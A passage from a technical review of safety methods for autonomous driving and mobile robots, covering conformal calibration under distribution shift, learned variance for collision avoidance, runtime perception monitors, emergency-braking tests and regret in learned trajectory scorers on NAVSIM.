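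A robust version requires a bound on the size of the change, but no knowledge of what changed. It enlarges the correction enough to cover every distribution within a distance $r$ of the calibration data. The simplest distance is total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. A procedure with an error rate of $\eta$ before the shift then has an error rate of at most $\eta+r$ after it. To keep the error rate within 10% under a shift of 5 percentage points, one calibrates for 5%. This doesn't work for rare dangers, because if the allowed error rate is 1 in 10,000, a shift of a tenth of a percentage point already exceeds it.

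Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep $r$ small. They assume the vehicle can observe a quantity that describes the shift, such as traffic density or visibility. A generative model learns how the behaviour of other agents depends on that quantity. While driving, the system measures the quantity, generates synthetic traffic to match, and calibrates on that traffic. The robust margin then has to cover only the difference between the synthetic and the real traffic. In a simulator of moving agents, the method kept its coverage under several shifts, while a planner calibrated once on the original data had more safety violations. If drivers' behaviour changes in a way the observed quantity doesn't reflect, the synthetic traffic will be wrong and the margin may be too small.

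Adaptive conformal prediction learns from outcomes as they arrive. After each forecast, the system notes whether the real outcome fell outside the predicted limit ($e_t=1$) or not ($e_t=0$), and adjusts the error rate it uses for the next limit:

$$\eta_{t+1}=\eta_t+\gamma(\eta-e_t).$$

With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, each success raises the allowance by 0.1 percentage points and each miss lowers it by 0.9, so the next limits are more cautious after a miss. If the allowance falls to zero or below, the system must treat every outcome as possible, and a car would have to stop.

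This method makes no assumption about the distribution. Over $t_{\max}$ steps, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most about $1/(\gamma t_{\max})$. This bound is one percentage point after 10,000 steps. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the bound shrinks to the size of the target only after about a million steps.

But the method only guarantees an average over time. Rahaman and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee safety at any particular moment. A vehicle that makes 900 correct forecasts on an empty motorway and then 100 wrong ones in town has met its 10% error target exactly. Driving on the empty motorway first makes the problem worse, because each correct forecast loosens the limit just before the harder driving begins.

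### Training the predicted variance on collisions

Another approach is to train the model to produce more useful uncertainty estimates, instead of correcting them afterwards. Two studies do this, both with slow-moving robots rather than cars.

Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues (2025), in *MonoMPC*, work with a small wheeled robot that has a single camera. Depth estimated from one image is unreliable, so a network takes the estimated depth and a proposed control sequence and predicts the smallest clearance along the path as a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The usual training loss for such a network is

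$$\frac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{(d-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $d$ is the clearance that a laser scanner measured. Each example has only one $d$ and no "true" variance, so the loss gives weak guidance on $\sigma$.

Sharma and colleagues therefore add a second task. They draw samples from the predicted Gaussian, compute how far each falls short of the required clearance, and train a classifier to predict from these shortfalls whether the path was safe. Training also adjusts $\sigma$ to reduce the classifier's error. Suppose the robot needs 0.3 m of clearance and the predicted mean is 0.5 m. With $\sigma=0.1$ m, about 2% of the samples fall short, and with $\sigma=0.5$ m, 34% do. The larger $\sigma$ makes a safe path harder to classify correctly, so training reduces $\sigma$ if the path was safe and increases it if the robot would have hit something.

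They drove the robot among cardboard boxes in 60 trials per version.

| Training of the variance | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|
| Usual loss and collision task | 6.6% |
| Usual loss only | 28.3% |
| Variance close to zero | 41.5% |

The versions with and without the collision task predicted similar means, so the variance probably explains most of the difference between them. Sharma and colleagues say that the usual loss produced too much variance, which made free space look risky. That should have made the robot get stuck, but no version did. Probability dilution may be a better explanation, because a very large variance makes a path into a box and a path past it look almost equally risky.

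*Don't Risk It!* (Pulicken, Nanwani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to moving crowds. Its planner, DRIP, uses one second of laser scans to forecast which areas people will occupy over the next two seconds, then predicts the mean and variance of the clearance at each step of a candidate path. A classifier trained on safe and unsafe paths again shapes the variance. The paper tests DRIP on a simulated robot in a lobby, with 100 runs for each crowd size, and with 50 runs after adding random errors of about 5 cm to the laser readings. The table compares DRIP's success rate with those of three other planners, one of which, SCOPE, also forecasts occupied areas.

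| Planner | 35 people | 35, with noise | 45 people | 45, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIP | 87% | 82% | 85% | 86% |
| SCOPE | 80% | 66% | 78% | 64% |
| DWA | 79% | 38% | 74% | 52% |
| TEB | 71% | 30% | 76% | 20% |

DRIP's lead over SCOPE is small enough to be chance without added noise, but chance does not easily explain the lead with it. The added noise is a shift in the inputs, and Pulicken and colleagues attribute DRIP's steadiness to a predicted variance that rises when the scans are noisy. However, the training data included many hours of real scans with sensor noise, so the noise was not wholly unfamiliar. The comparison is also with other planners, not with a version of DRIP that has ordinary variance training. DRIP succeeded in 17 of 20 indoor runs on a real robot and a motorised wheelchair.

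Neither study compares predicted risks with observed frequencies. Both planners minimise a distance between the sampled shortfalls and zero, not a probability. Pulicken and colleagues describe their variance as "well-calibrated" because the best of several sampled clearances came close to the true one, but that can happen even if the samples are spread far too widely.

DRIP also draws an independent error for each of the 20 steps and takes the smallest clearance. If the mean clearance is the same at every step and the real error persists along the path, this minimum is on average almost two standard deviations too low. Training on collisions can compensate by shrinking the variance. The planner may then choose good paths, but the variance no longer describes the prediction error.

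### Should a monitor detect unfamiliar inputs or predict failures?

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), a survey, describes monitors that raise an alarm when an input differs from the training data and monitors that learn to recognise failures.

While driving, a vehicle has no ground truth to compare its perception with, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains, but it can detect inputs that don't resemble what it normally receives. A failure predictor needs examples of failures, and the worst failures may never have been recorded. Kahn and colleagues warned that its output may mean nothing for a completely new kind of scene. A novelty detector can learn from safe driving alone. The crash test by Filos and colleagues supports this view, since disagreement between networks trained only on expert driving gave warning of crashes on new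 roads. Detecting novelty also matters for calibration, because temperature scaling and split conformal prediction both assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. Before the outcome is known, a vehicle can check that assumption only for the inputs.

In experiments on standard image datasets, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that very good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety and don't identify the monitor that is best at catching errors. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) explains that this happens because unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones can be dangerous.

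In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scenes, 50 are unfamiliar and 5 of those are dangerous, while 20 of the 950 familiar scenes are dangerous. A novelty detector that identifies unfamiliar scenes perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%, raises 50 alarms, 45 of them for safe scenes, and misses 20 of the 25 dangerous scenes.

Results from Xiong and colleagues support the same conclusion. They retrained the later parts of two planners five times with different random seeds and used the spread of the planned end points as a risk score. Its AUROC for collisions was 59.9% on UniAD and 62.7% on VAD, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When they instead counted how many of the five planners predicted a collision for their own plan, the AUROC rose to 81.5% and 70.0%. Both scores used the same networks, so the improvement came from measuring predicted collisions instead of disagreement between plans.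 In simulated emergencies, the spread of plans under Monte Carlo dropout had an AUROC of 50.4%, compared with 87.2% for RiskMonitor-G.

These tests are inconclusive because each group tested its own method under conditions that favored it. Xiong and colleagues trained and tested RiskMonitor on different drives from the same dataset, or on different scenes from the same simulator, so its training data included failures much like those it had to predict. Filos and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar roads, and their planners crashed often on them, so novelty coincided with danger.

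Guérin and colleagues rightly argue that a monitor should be judged by the dangers it misses and the false alarms it raises, whatever method it uses. A failure predictor may still need a novelty check, because its score alone doesn't show when it is no longer meaningful. The two alarms also call for different responses, since a predicted collision may justify hard braking, while an unfamiliar but quiet street calls for lower speed and a longer following distance. Measuring how much each alarm contributes would require collisions in conditions absent from training, and enough safe driving in those same conditions to count the false alarms.

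## Simulation experiments in which the estimate triggers braking or rejects a plan

Closed-loop simulation can show how many crashes still happen when alarms trigger braking. If the test includes ordinary driving, it can also show how often the car brakes needlessly.

### Braking at RiskMonitor's first alarm

Xiong and colleagues tested RiskMonitor's braking with UniAD in the NeuroNCAP simulator. They used 20 scenarios built on 14 recorded scenes. Another road user stands in the way in ten scenarios, approaches head-on in five and comes from the side in five. They ran each scenario 50 times per monitor.

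The car first repeats two or three steps of the recorded drive. Then UniAD takes over, and the monitor scores every step. At the first alarm the car brakes to a standstill and stays there. The simulator eases the brake below 4 m/s, so a stop from 15 m/s takes about 20 m instead of 18.75 m.

Each monitor scored only scenes it had not trained on, and each threshold was set on other held-out scenes. For RiskMonitor-G, the version with geometry, the five thresholds ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. On the scenes used to set these thresholds, the monitors caught 44% to 97% of dangerous steps and raised false alarms on 6% to 20% of safe ones. One threshold was set on a single scene with no head-on scenario but was used in two of the five head-on tests.

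The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision. The rule applies the 1.0 m test to UniAD's own predictions, and RiskMonitor-T uses only tokens.

| Scenario | No monitor | RiskMonitor-G | RiskMonitor-T | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| Head-on | 85.2% | 55.6% | 43.6% | 81.6% |
| Side | 70.0% | 14.8% | 30.0% | 16.8% |
| Average of the three | 63.9% | 23.7% | 26.5% | 33.3% |

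The average gives the three types equal weight, although half of the runs are of the stationary type. If every run is weighted equally, the collision rate falls from 57.1% to 17.9% with RiskMonitor-G, 21.4% with RiskMonitor-T and 25.3% with the rule.

All three monitors greatly reduce collisions, but the advantage of RiskMonitor-G over the rule is less certain. In the stationary and side scenarios, the two are within two percentage points of each other. Head-on scenarios account for 8.7 of the 9.6 points between their averages. There are only five head-on scenarios, so if the outcome changed in every run of one, the head-on rate would move by 20 points. Xiong and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these rates. Their rerun of UniAD without a monitor also came out almost five points below the published 68.7%.

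Even with the best monitor, 43.6% of head-on runs end in a collision. Two cars that start 60 m apart and each drive at 15 m/s toward the other meet after two seconds, but the ego vehicle needs two and a half seconds to stop. Stopping also leaves it in the other car's path, so steering may be the only way to avoid a collision. The collision rates don't separate crashes without an alarm from crashes that happened despite braking, so it is unclear how much a better estimator could help when the fallback is braking.

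The monitors ranked differently by AUROC than in the braking test. On single steps in NeuroNCAP, the rule had an AUROC of 79.8% and RiskMonitor-T 77.6%, yet braking on RiskMonitor-T's alarms resulted in fewer collisions. Neither difference is well established, but the two measures are not equivalent. AUROC compares individual steps, while the brake stays on once triggered, so a single alarm is sufficient if it comes early enough.

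Every scenario in this test is dangerous, so a false alarm a second before the danger develops also stops the car and may prevent the crash. With a false-alarm rate of 10% per step and independent errors, six safe steps would produce at least one alarm in 47% of runs. Xiong and colleagues did not include a car that brakes from the first step regardless of risk, which would have shown how much of the benefit comes from braking alone. They also did not measure the harm from needless braking, and they don't claim that the monitor is ready for the road.

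### An earlier safeguard that counted interventions

Cao and colleagues had already measured both collisions and interventions in 2020. Their safeguard intervenes when another course of action looks sufficiently better than letting the driving policy continue:

$$Q(s,a)-Q_{\pi}(s,a)>c.$$

Here a higher $Q$ means safer driving, unlike in a safety critic. The first term is the value of the alternative, and the second is the value of the current policy $\pi$. Monte Carlo tree search estimates both by simulating the traffic up to nine seconds ahead. It tries the driving policy first and explores other actions mainly when that policy looks risky. The safeguard may act only if the gap to the car in front is also shorter than the RSS distance.

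The safeguard decides whether to veto a plan by comparing it with the fallback, and the collision probability needed to trigger a veto depends on when the crash would occur. Each safe step of 0.75 s earns 5 points, and each later step counts 5% less than the one before, so 12 safe steps are worth about 46 points. The threshold $c$ is 1 point. If the fallback is perfectly safe, the safeguard intervenes when the policy's chance of crashing exceeds 2.2% for a crash in the first step or 35% for a crash in the last.

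Cao and colleagues tested the safeguard on a simulated three-lane motorway with deliberately aggressive traffic. Each row below covers 15,000 runs of up to 30 seconds. The worst-case safeguard assumes that other drivers may do the most dangerous thing they can, and brakes or changes lane accordingly.

| Driving policy | Safeguard | Allowed responses | Collisions | Interventions per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
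| Stays in lane | RSS | brake | 61 | 92.6 |
| Stays in lane | Adaptive | brake | 54 | 58.3 |
| Stays in lane | Worst-case | brake, change lane | 66 | 96.3 |
| Stays in lane | Adaptive | brake, change lane | 43 | 51.0 |
| Changes lanes | Worst-case | brake, change lane | 106 | 167.7 |
| Changes lanes | Adaptive | brake, change lane | 78 | 80.5 |

The adaptive safeguard intervened 37% to 52% less often, with no increase in collisions. The evidence that it reduced collisions is weaker, since a drop from 61 to 54 could easily be chance. When Cao and colleagues reweighted the same runs to represent ordinary traffic, the drop was larger, from 8.0 to 4.8 collisions per million kilometres, but this result depends on the weights given to a few dozen crashes.

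The comparison has no run without a safeguard, so it doesn't show how many collisions either kind prevented. Its intervention count includes necessary ones. The test also favours the adaptive safeguard, because its search simulates other drivers with the same type of model that controls the test traffic. The search only has to estimate each driver's settings, such as preferred gap and speed. Real drivers don't follow such a model, so the search would probably predict them less well.

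### Fewer at-fault crashes, more rear-end crashes

In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026), a learned driving policy without an emergency brake often ran into slower or stationary vehicles. In 64% of its frontal collisions, its last plan contained no braking.

The added brake uses a formula instead of a learned risk score. An object detector finds road users in the front camera image, and the system looks for the nearest one within 1.3 m of the planned path. From the distance $d$ along the path and the closing speed $c$, it computes a margin $g$ and the deceleration needed to stop within that margin:

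$$g=d-2.5\text{ m}-(0.4\text{ s})\,c,\qquad a_{\text{req}}=\frac{c^2}{2g}.$$

The brake activates when $g$ is zero or less, or when $a_{\text{req}}$ exceeds 3 m/s². A car travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary one would start braking 46 m away, at a moderate 3.6 m/s².

Hiratsuka and colleagues compared the policy with and without this brake on 150 scenes in the AlpaSim simulator, running every scene twice. The table gives the number of scenes affected in the first and second runs.

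| Outcome | Without the brake | With the brake |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | 35 and 33 | 12 and 10 |
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind | 15 and 15 | 25 and 23 |
| The car leaves the road | 22 and 23 | 27 and 31 |

At-fault collisions fell by about two thirds. Collisions of both kinds together fell by only 26% in the first runs (from 50 to 37) and 31% in the second (from 48 to 33), assuming that no scene appears in both rows. Some of the additional departures from the road may also be an effect of the brake, since a run ends at the first collision and a car that avoids one has more time to make another mistake.

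The score does not fully reflect this drawback. An at-fault collision reduces a scene's score to zero, while a rear-end collision only stops the car from earning more progress. Hiratsuka and colleagues point out that the score therefore rewards cautious braking, and that causing rear-end collisions would be a severe hazard on a real road. In three scenes where the policy had earned a full score, adding the brake led to a new at-fault collision.

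They chose the settings by replaying recorded runs of the policy without the brake, 41 of which ended in a frontal collision and 62 without incident. Three of the settings they tried show the trade-off, and they used the second.

| Setting | Collisions with braking at least 1 s before impact | Incident-free runs with braking |
|---|---|---|
| Full width of each detected box, 1.6 m either side of the path | 36 of 41 | 38 of 62 |
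| Middle 40% of each box, 1.3 m either side | 29 of 41 | 19 of 62 |
| As above, with a higher braking threshold and a smaller stopping gap | 24 of 41 | 15 of 62 |

Even with the chosen setting, the system braked in nearly a third of the runs that would have ended safely without it. Many false alarms in early trials came from parked cars. When a parked car was seen at an angle, its detection box was wider than the car, and a corner of the box reached into the planned path. Using only the middle of each box and narrowing the corridor checked for obstacles removed many of these false alarms, but also made the system miss real obstacles. In the first runs with the brake, 6 of the 12 remaining at-fault collisions involved obstacles about 2 m to the side that entered the corridor late or not at all.

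The replay and the main test used the same 150 scenes, so results on new scenes may be worse. The replay also assumes that the car continues its recorded motion even after the brake is applied.

Braking can also make the current plan unsafe to resume. The policy makes a new plan every half second, and each plan specifies where the car should be at set times. A car that has just braked is far behind those positions, so if it resumed the old plan, it would accelerate towards the obstacle to catch up. Hiratsuka and colleagues therefore hold the speed for a tenth of a second after the brake releases and request a new plan.

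A fixed corridor width is also a weakness on bends, because the front corner of a car swings outside the path of its rear axle. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, calculate the whole area the car's body will sweep along the planned path. They placed an obstacle at the outer edge of simulated turns and compared three ways of drawing the corridor. The car detected the obstacle in every trial, and in time to stop, only when it used the swept area. With a parallelogram it detected the obstacle too late, and with a simpler strip it often missed the obstacle.

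Better perception can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tests a method that gives a planner hypothetical objects to find where a real one would matter, then runs the object detector in those places. On 155 simulated routes, each run with three random seeds, this method had the fewest unnecessary hard-braking events and missed the fewest episodes that required braking.

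The test also separates collisions that braking could have prevented from those it could not. At 15 m/s, a frontal collision counts as preventable only if the need to brake arose at least 2.9 seconds before contact. Most collisions on these routes do not meet criteria like this one, so the total number of crashes would be a poor measure of the braking. *Check Your Blind Spots* therefore presents its results as describing braking behaviour, not driving safety.

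### Giving a planner the wrong uncertainty

Serfling and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the planner that weighs candidate paths by collision risk, whereas all the tests above left the estimator's errors as they were. Their simulated robot drives 36 m along a featureless corridor among pedestrians, at up to 1 m/s. It must estimate its own position (localisation) and predict where people will walk. Serfling and colleagues made the uncertainty of each estimate either too small or too large and ran every combination at least 100 times.

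The overstatement in the predictions is large. In the published formula, the variance of a pedestrian's predicted position grows by a further 20% at each of the 40 steps in the two-second forecast, which alone makes the standard deviation 38 times as large by the end.

The table shows results for the most crowded of three scenes. Success means reaching the goal area. The collision rate is the share of time steps in which the robot's centre is less than 0.8 m from a person's centre.

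| Prediction uncertainty | Localisation uncertainty | Success | Average predicted risk | Collision rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| too small | too small | 87.7% | 0.09% | 4.82% | 0.80 m/s |
| too small | too large | 47.3% | 0.04% | 5.31% | 0.80 m/s |
| too large | too small | 95.4% | 1.59% | 4.06% | 0.72 m/s |
| too large | too large | 67.3% | 0.76% | 4.83% | 0.80 m/s |

Serfling and colleagues emphasise the last two rows. Adding localisation uncertainty to an already overstated prediction uncertainty cut success from 95.4% to 67.3%. The robot also sped up while its predicted risk halved. They attribute this to probability dilution and argue that the calculated risk fell below the planner's threshold.

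The other rows don't support blaming the combination. Overstating localisation uncertainty lowered success even more, by 40 points, when prediction uncertainty was too small. When localisation uncertainty was already too large, also overstating prediction uncertainty raised success from 47.3% to 67.3%. The medium-density scene shows the same pattern, with success falling from 99.1% to 83.7% in one case and from 98.8% to 91.4% in the other. In the least crowded scene, success hardly changed.

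Localisation uncertainty alone may still dilute predicted risk, which fell in all six comparisons across the three scenes when that uncertainty increased. The robot tracks its position with many simulated guesses, and the experiment raised the uncertainty by adding more random motion to each guess. This probably also made the position estimate less accurate, especially in a corridor without landmarks. A robot that misjudges its position may fail to reach the goal for reasons unrelated to collision risk. In the comparison that Serfling and colleagues emphasise, the collision rate rose only from 4.06% to 4.83%. If this rate covers only successful runs, as in their comparison of planners, it may omit the worst cases.

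Predicted risk was below the observed collision rate in every setting of all three scenes. In the crowded scene, it was too low by a factor of 2.6 to about 130. Even for the robot with overstated prediction uncertainty, which drove most cautiously, the predicted risk was lower than the rate at which it came too close to someone.

Part of this gap arises because the predicted risk and the observed rate cover different areas. The planner computes the probability that a person's centre lies inside a 0.8 m square centred on the robot. The observed rate includes everyone within a circle of radius 0.8 m, which has about three times the area. If people were spread evenly around the robot, the predicted risk would be about a third of the observed rate even with perfect uncertainty estimates. This could explain the whole gap in the third row, but only part of the gap in the others.

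The Brier scores confirm that the forecasts contain little information. In the third row for the crowded scene, the planner scores 0.035, while always predicting zero risk would score 0.041. When prediction uncertainty is too small and localisation uncertainty is too large, the planner and the zero-risk forecast both score 0.053.

The published description also leaves the rejection rule unclear. One equation requires the collision probability at each step to be at most $1-\sigma$, and another rejects a candidate only if its estimated risk exceeds $\sigma$. Serfling and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.95, so the limit is 5% under the first equation and 95% under the second.

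Under the second rule, the planner could never reject a path. Its risk estimate is the area of the square, 0.64 m², multiplied by an average of products of two probabilities. Each product is at most 1, so the estimate can't exceed 0.64. Risk would then affect the choice of path only through the cost that the planner adds for it. Dilution could still lower that cost for dangerous paths, but their risk would be below the threshold even without dilution. If the software uses the 5% limit instead, the threshold explanation remains possible. Counting the paths that the planner rejected in each setting would show which rule it followed.

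## Tests of choosing among candidate trajectories

A planner that drives the candidate trajectory with the best estimated score will, in theory, tend to choose candidates that its scorer overrates (the optimizer's curse). Researchers can check whether this happens on recorded driving by using a simulator to rate every candidate afterwards and identify the one the planner should have chosen.

### How a trajectory scorer learns

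Hydra-MDP, a planner from 2024, is an early example of the usual method. It chooses from a list of trajectories that is the same in every scene. A rule-based simulator rates these trajectories in each training scene for collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, progress and comfort. A network then learns to predict the ratings from sensor data. The simulator requires the future movements of other road users, which aren't available while driving, so on the road the planner uses the network's predictions instead.

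*DriveSuprim* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on this method. Its network encodes each trajectory as a list of numbers, relates it to the camera images by cross-attention, and has a separate output for each rating. Training minimises the cross-entropy between outputs and ratings, the same kind of loss that Wulfe and colleagues used for collision labels. Another term in the loss rewards closeness to the human driver's path.

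Most trajectories on such a list are obviously bad in any given scene. A network trained on all of them mainly learns to reject the bad ones and gets little practice at distinguishing the best trajectory from one that is slightly too close to a parked car. DriveSuprim therefore scores in two stages. According to *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the first stage narrows 8,192 candidates to 256, and a second network, trained only on candidates that pass the first stage, rescores the 256.

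DriveSuprim also softens the labels. A rating can jump from 1 to 0 when a trajectory crosses a threshold, so two nearly identical trajectories may have opposite labels. A slowly updated copy of the network scores each trajectory, and the label moves towards that score by at most a set amount. With a limit of 0.1, for example, a label of 0 could rise to at most 0.1.

Sharp turns are another weak point, because only 8% of the human paths in the data turn by more than 30 degrees. Yao and colleagues create more sharp turns by shifting the camera images sideways, as if the car were pointing in a different direction, and rotating the human path to match.

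### The NAVSIM score

Most of these scorers train and compete on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives. A plan consists of eight positions and headings over four seconds. The simulator has a controller steer a simple vehicle model along the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The plan's score is

$$\text{PDMS}=100\cdot NC\cdot DAC\cdot\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}.$$

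In the predictive driver model score (PDMS), $NC$ is 1 if the vehicle causes no collision, and $DAC$ is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. $EP$ measures progress, $TTC$ measures whether the time to collision stays long enough, and $C$ measures comfort.

A plan that fails only the time-to-collision test loses 42 points, but a plan that causes a collision scores 0 because $NC$ multiplies the rest of the score. Suppose a fast trajectory earns full marks for progress but hits a cyclist, and a slower one makes 80% of the progress and hits nothing. Their true scores are 0 and 91.7. If the scorer wrongly predicts 0.95 for the fast trajectory's $NC$ and 1 for everything else, its estimated score is 95. That one wrong term leads the planner to choose the fast trajectory and score 0 instead of 91.7.

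To avoid this, the scorer must predict an $NC$ below 0.917 for the fast trajectory. The formula therefore allows considerable risk even when the scorer is accurate. If the fast trajectory had an 8% chance of causing a collision, it would get 92 points and still rank first.

A path's true score can also change sharply over a few centimetres. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) rated 21,882 paths for one scene in which the car comes to a stop. Moving the requested end point 5 cm sideways changed the score from 100 to 0, because the car then caused a collision. At that distance along the road, the band of high-scoring end points was 30 cm wide. To rank such paths correctly, a scorer that works from camera images would have to locate the band's edge to within a few centimetres.

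### Regret, and scorers that meet the wrong candidates

Regret is the true score of the best available candidate minus the true score of the chosen one:

$$\text{regret}=\max_i J_i-J_{\text{chosen}}.$$

Yao and colleagues measured how much choosing better candidates would raise the score. Their scorer's top-ranked candidate averaged 91.9. The best of its top four averaged 94.5 and the best of its top 256 averaged 98.7, so the regret within those 256 was 6.8 points.

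In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) examine regret in more detail with a planner called DriveSTA, which generates 64 proposals for each scene. A later stage can adjust all 64 with a diffusion model, a network that produces trajectories by gradually removing noise, and score them again. To train DriveSTA, they bent and stretched the human path in each recorded scene and rated the results in the simulator. Of the 317 million paths they kept, 49% scored 100 and 34% scored zero. They used the best and most varied paths as additional targets for the proposals, and also trained the scorer on the failures.

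The table gives averages over 12,146 test scenes.

| Training of the planner | Chosen | Best available | Regret | Chosen plan scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals, human path as only target | 93.92 | 99.31 | 5.39 | 2.19% |
| Proposals, added targets and failures | 94.76 | 99.75 | 4.99 | 1.86% |
| Adjusted proposals, human path as target | 93.24 | 96.94 | 3.70 | 1.84% |
| Adjusted proposals, one added target each | 94.75 | 99.77 | 5.03 | 1.89% |

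The pool almost always contains an excellent plan, so the scorer's choice limits the result. Most of the regret comes from imperfect plans rather than disastrous ones. In the second row, plans with a score of zero account for at most 1.86 of the 4.99 points, and the rest comes from plans that lose points for progress, time to collision or comfort.

Low regret does not indicate good driving either. The third row has the lowest regret because its candidate pool is worse. Improving the targets for the adjustment raised the best available score by 2.83 points and the chosen score by 1.51, so the chosen trajectories gained about half as much as the best available ones, and regret grew. This weakens the most pessimistic reading of the theory, in which better candidates only give a scorer more ways to choose badly.

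Regret is zero or positive by definition, so positive regret doesn't prove that selection exploits errors. A scorer that chose at random would also have substantial regret. The direct test would compare the chosen plan's predicted score with its true score, but the DriveSTA results contain only the true scores.

A more informative experiment swaps the scorers but keeps the same pools. One scorer was trained on the initial proposals and the other on the adjusted ones.

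| Scorer trained on | Choosing among initial proposals | Choosing among adjusted proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Initial proposals | 94.42 | 93.53 |
| Adjusted proposals | 93.86 | 94.72 |

Each scorer chooses better from the kind of pool it was trained on. The drop in the top row is more serious because the scorer, which had never seen adjusted trajectories, chose worse plans from a pool that was better on average. In a separate check on 128 scenes, adjustment raised the average candidate from 75.2 to 81.1 and left the best one almost unchanged. The scorer trained on adjusted proposals also receives video features but still does worse on the initial proposals, so better inputs can't explain the pattern.

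This supports the theory's prediction that a scorer's errors depend on which candidates the planner gives it. It also means that improving a planner can make an existing scorer less reliable. The size of the effect is less certain, because Rao and colleagues trained each version only once and picked the checkpoint that did best on the test scenes.

Adjusting a trajectory can also change its score. In the check on 128 scenes, 3,958 proposals scored at least 95 before the adjustment. Of these, 378 fell below 95 afterwards and 146 fell to zero. A planner that changes a trajectory after scoring it, for instance to smooth it, has to score it again.

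### Training on trajectories near the boundary

If scorers fail where a small shift separates safe from dangerous, more training examples from there should help. A good planner supplies few of them. Li and colleagues tested this with two planners whose weights they left unchanged, DiffusionDrive, which proposes 20 trajectories per scene, and MeanFuser, which proposes 8. Their scorer consists of nine small networks, one for each term of the newer NAVSIM score:

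$$\text{EPDMS}=100\cdot NC\cdot DAC\cdot DDC\cdot TLC\cdot\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,LK+2\,HC+2\,EC}{16}.$$

$DDC$ and $TLC$ cover driving direction and traffic lights. $LK$ stands for lane keeping, and $HC$ and $EC$ are two measures of comfort.

The new examples are copies of the human path, displaced either sideways towards the edge of the road or forwards towards the vehicle ahead. Each displacement grows smoothly over the first 10 m, so the car moves gradually towards the hazard instead of jumping. Each direction gives up to four examples, one near miss and three violations. If the human driver stayed 1 m from the edge of the road, the sideways near miss comes within 0.30 m of the edge, and the violations cross it by 0.15, 0.35 and 0.60 m. The forward near miss leaves a gap of 0.5 m to the vehicle ahead, and the violations overlap it by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 m.

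The simulator's controller doesn't follow a plan exactly and can smooth away a crossing of a few centimetres. For the sideways examples, a search therefore simulates many displacements and selects the smallest one that produces the intended distance when the controller drives the displaced plan.

Li and colleagues trained another scorer on the same number of random examples to test whether the design matters or only the amount of data. The table gives the average EPDMS over three training runs.

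| Training examples | DiffusionDrive | MeanFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's own proposals | 89.71 | 90.12 |
| With random examples added | 89.72 | 90.22 |
| With near-boundary examples added | 90.05 | 90.41 |
| Best available proposal | 95.87 | 94.33 |

The near-boundary examples helped both planners, while random ones did almost nothing for DiffusionDrive and little for MeanFuser. The gains are probably real, since training runs differ by less than 0.1 points, but they close only about 6% to 7% of the gap to the best available proposal. With MeanFuser, the share of scenes in which the chosen plan left the road or caused a collision fell from 3.70% to 3.35%, a reduction of about 42 scenes out of 12,146. Almost all of this reduction came from plans staying on the road. The improvement in the collision term was no larger than the variation between training runs.

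The scorer became slightly more cautious in exchange. Progress and lane keeping both fell a little on both planners, by at most 0.21 points.

These results give the theory limited support. Training on examples from near the boundary reduces bad choices, so errors there cause some of them. But over 90% of the gap remains, so either most of the regret has other causes or training on these examples doesn't make the scorer locate the boundary precisely enough. In a comparable DriveSTA test, replaying a broad mix of good and bad archived paths lowered the chosen score by 0.11 points, which fits the finding that extra examples help only when they come from near the boundary.

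The learned scorer still chose clearly better trajectories than the planner did. DiffusionDrive's own choices averaged 88.3, while those of the scorer trained only on the planner's proposals averaged 89.7. This gain of 1.4 was more than three times the further gain from adding near-boundary examples.

### Searching harder against a fixed scorer

The theory's sharpest prediction is for a planner that searches widely for high scores from a fixed scorer. DriveTTO tests this case. In one experiment, Rao and colleagues took the 64 highest-ranked proposals from each of six published planners and added 960 variations with different end points, shapes, timing or controls. The same scorer, taken from the planner DrivoR, chose first from the original proposals and then from the enlarged pool. The table gives the changes in points.

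| Planner | Best available | Chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTRS | +1.47 | −1.49 | +2.96 |
| GTRS | +0.50 | −1.50 | +2.00 |
| Hydra-MDP | +0.49 | −1.75 | +2.24 |
| iPad | +0.36 | −1.88 | +2.24 |
| RAP-DINO | +0.45 | −1.49 | +1.93 |
| DrivoR | +0.22 | −1.89 | +2.11 |

The chosen trajectories got worse in every case, even though every candidate pool improved. The 95% intervals for the change in chosen score are all below zero, and the smallest loss is about 1.1 points. Of the results here, this is the strongest support for the claim that selection exploits scorer errors.

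The loss depends on the kind of candidates as well as their number. Of the 960 variations, 576 came from a search that used DrivoR's predictions to find promising changes, so they were especially likely to be ones that DrivoR misjudged. The variations may also have shapes that were rare in the scorer's training data. A pool of 960 ordinary proposals might cause a smaller loss.

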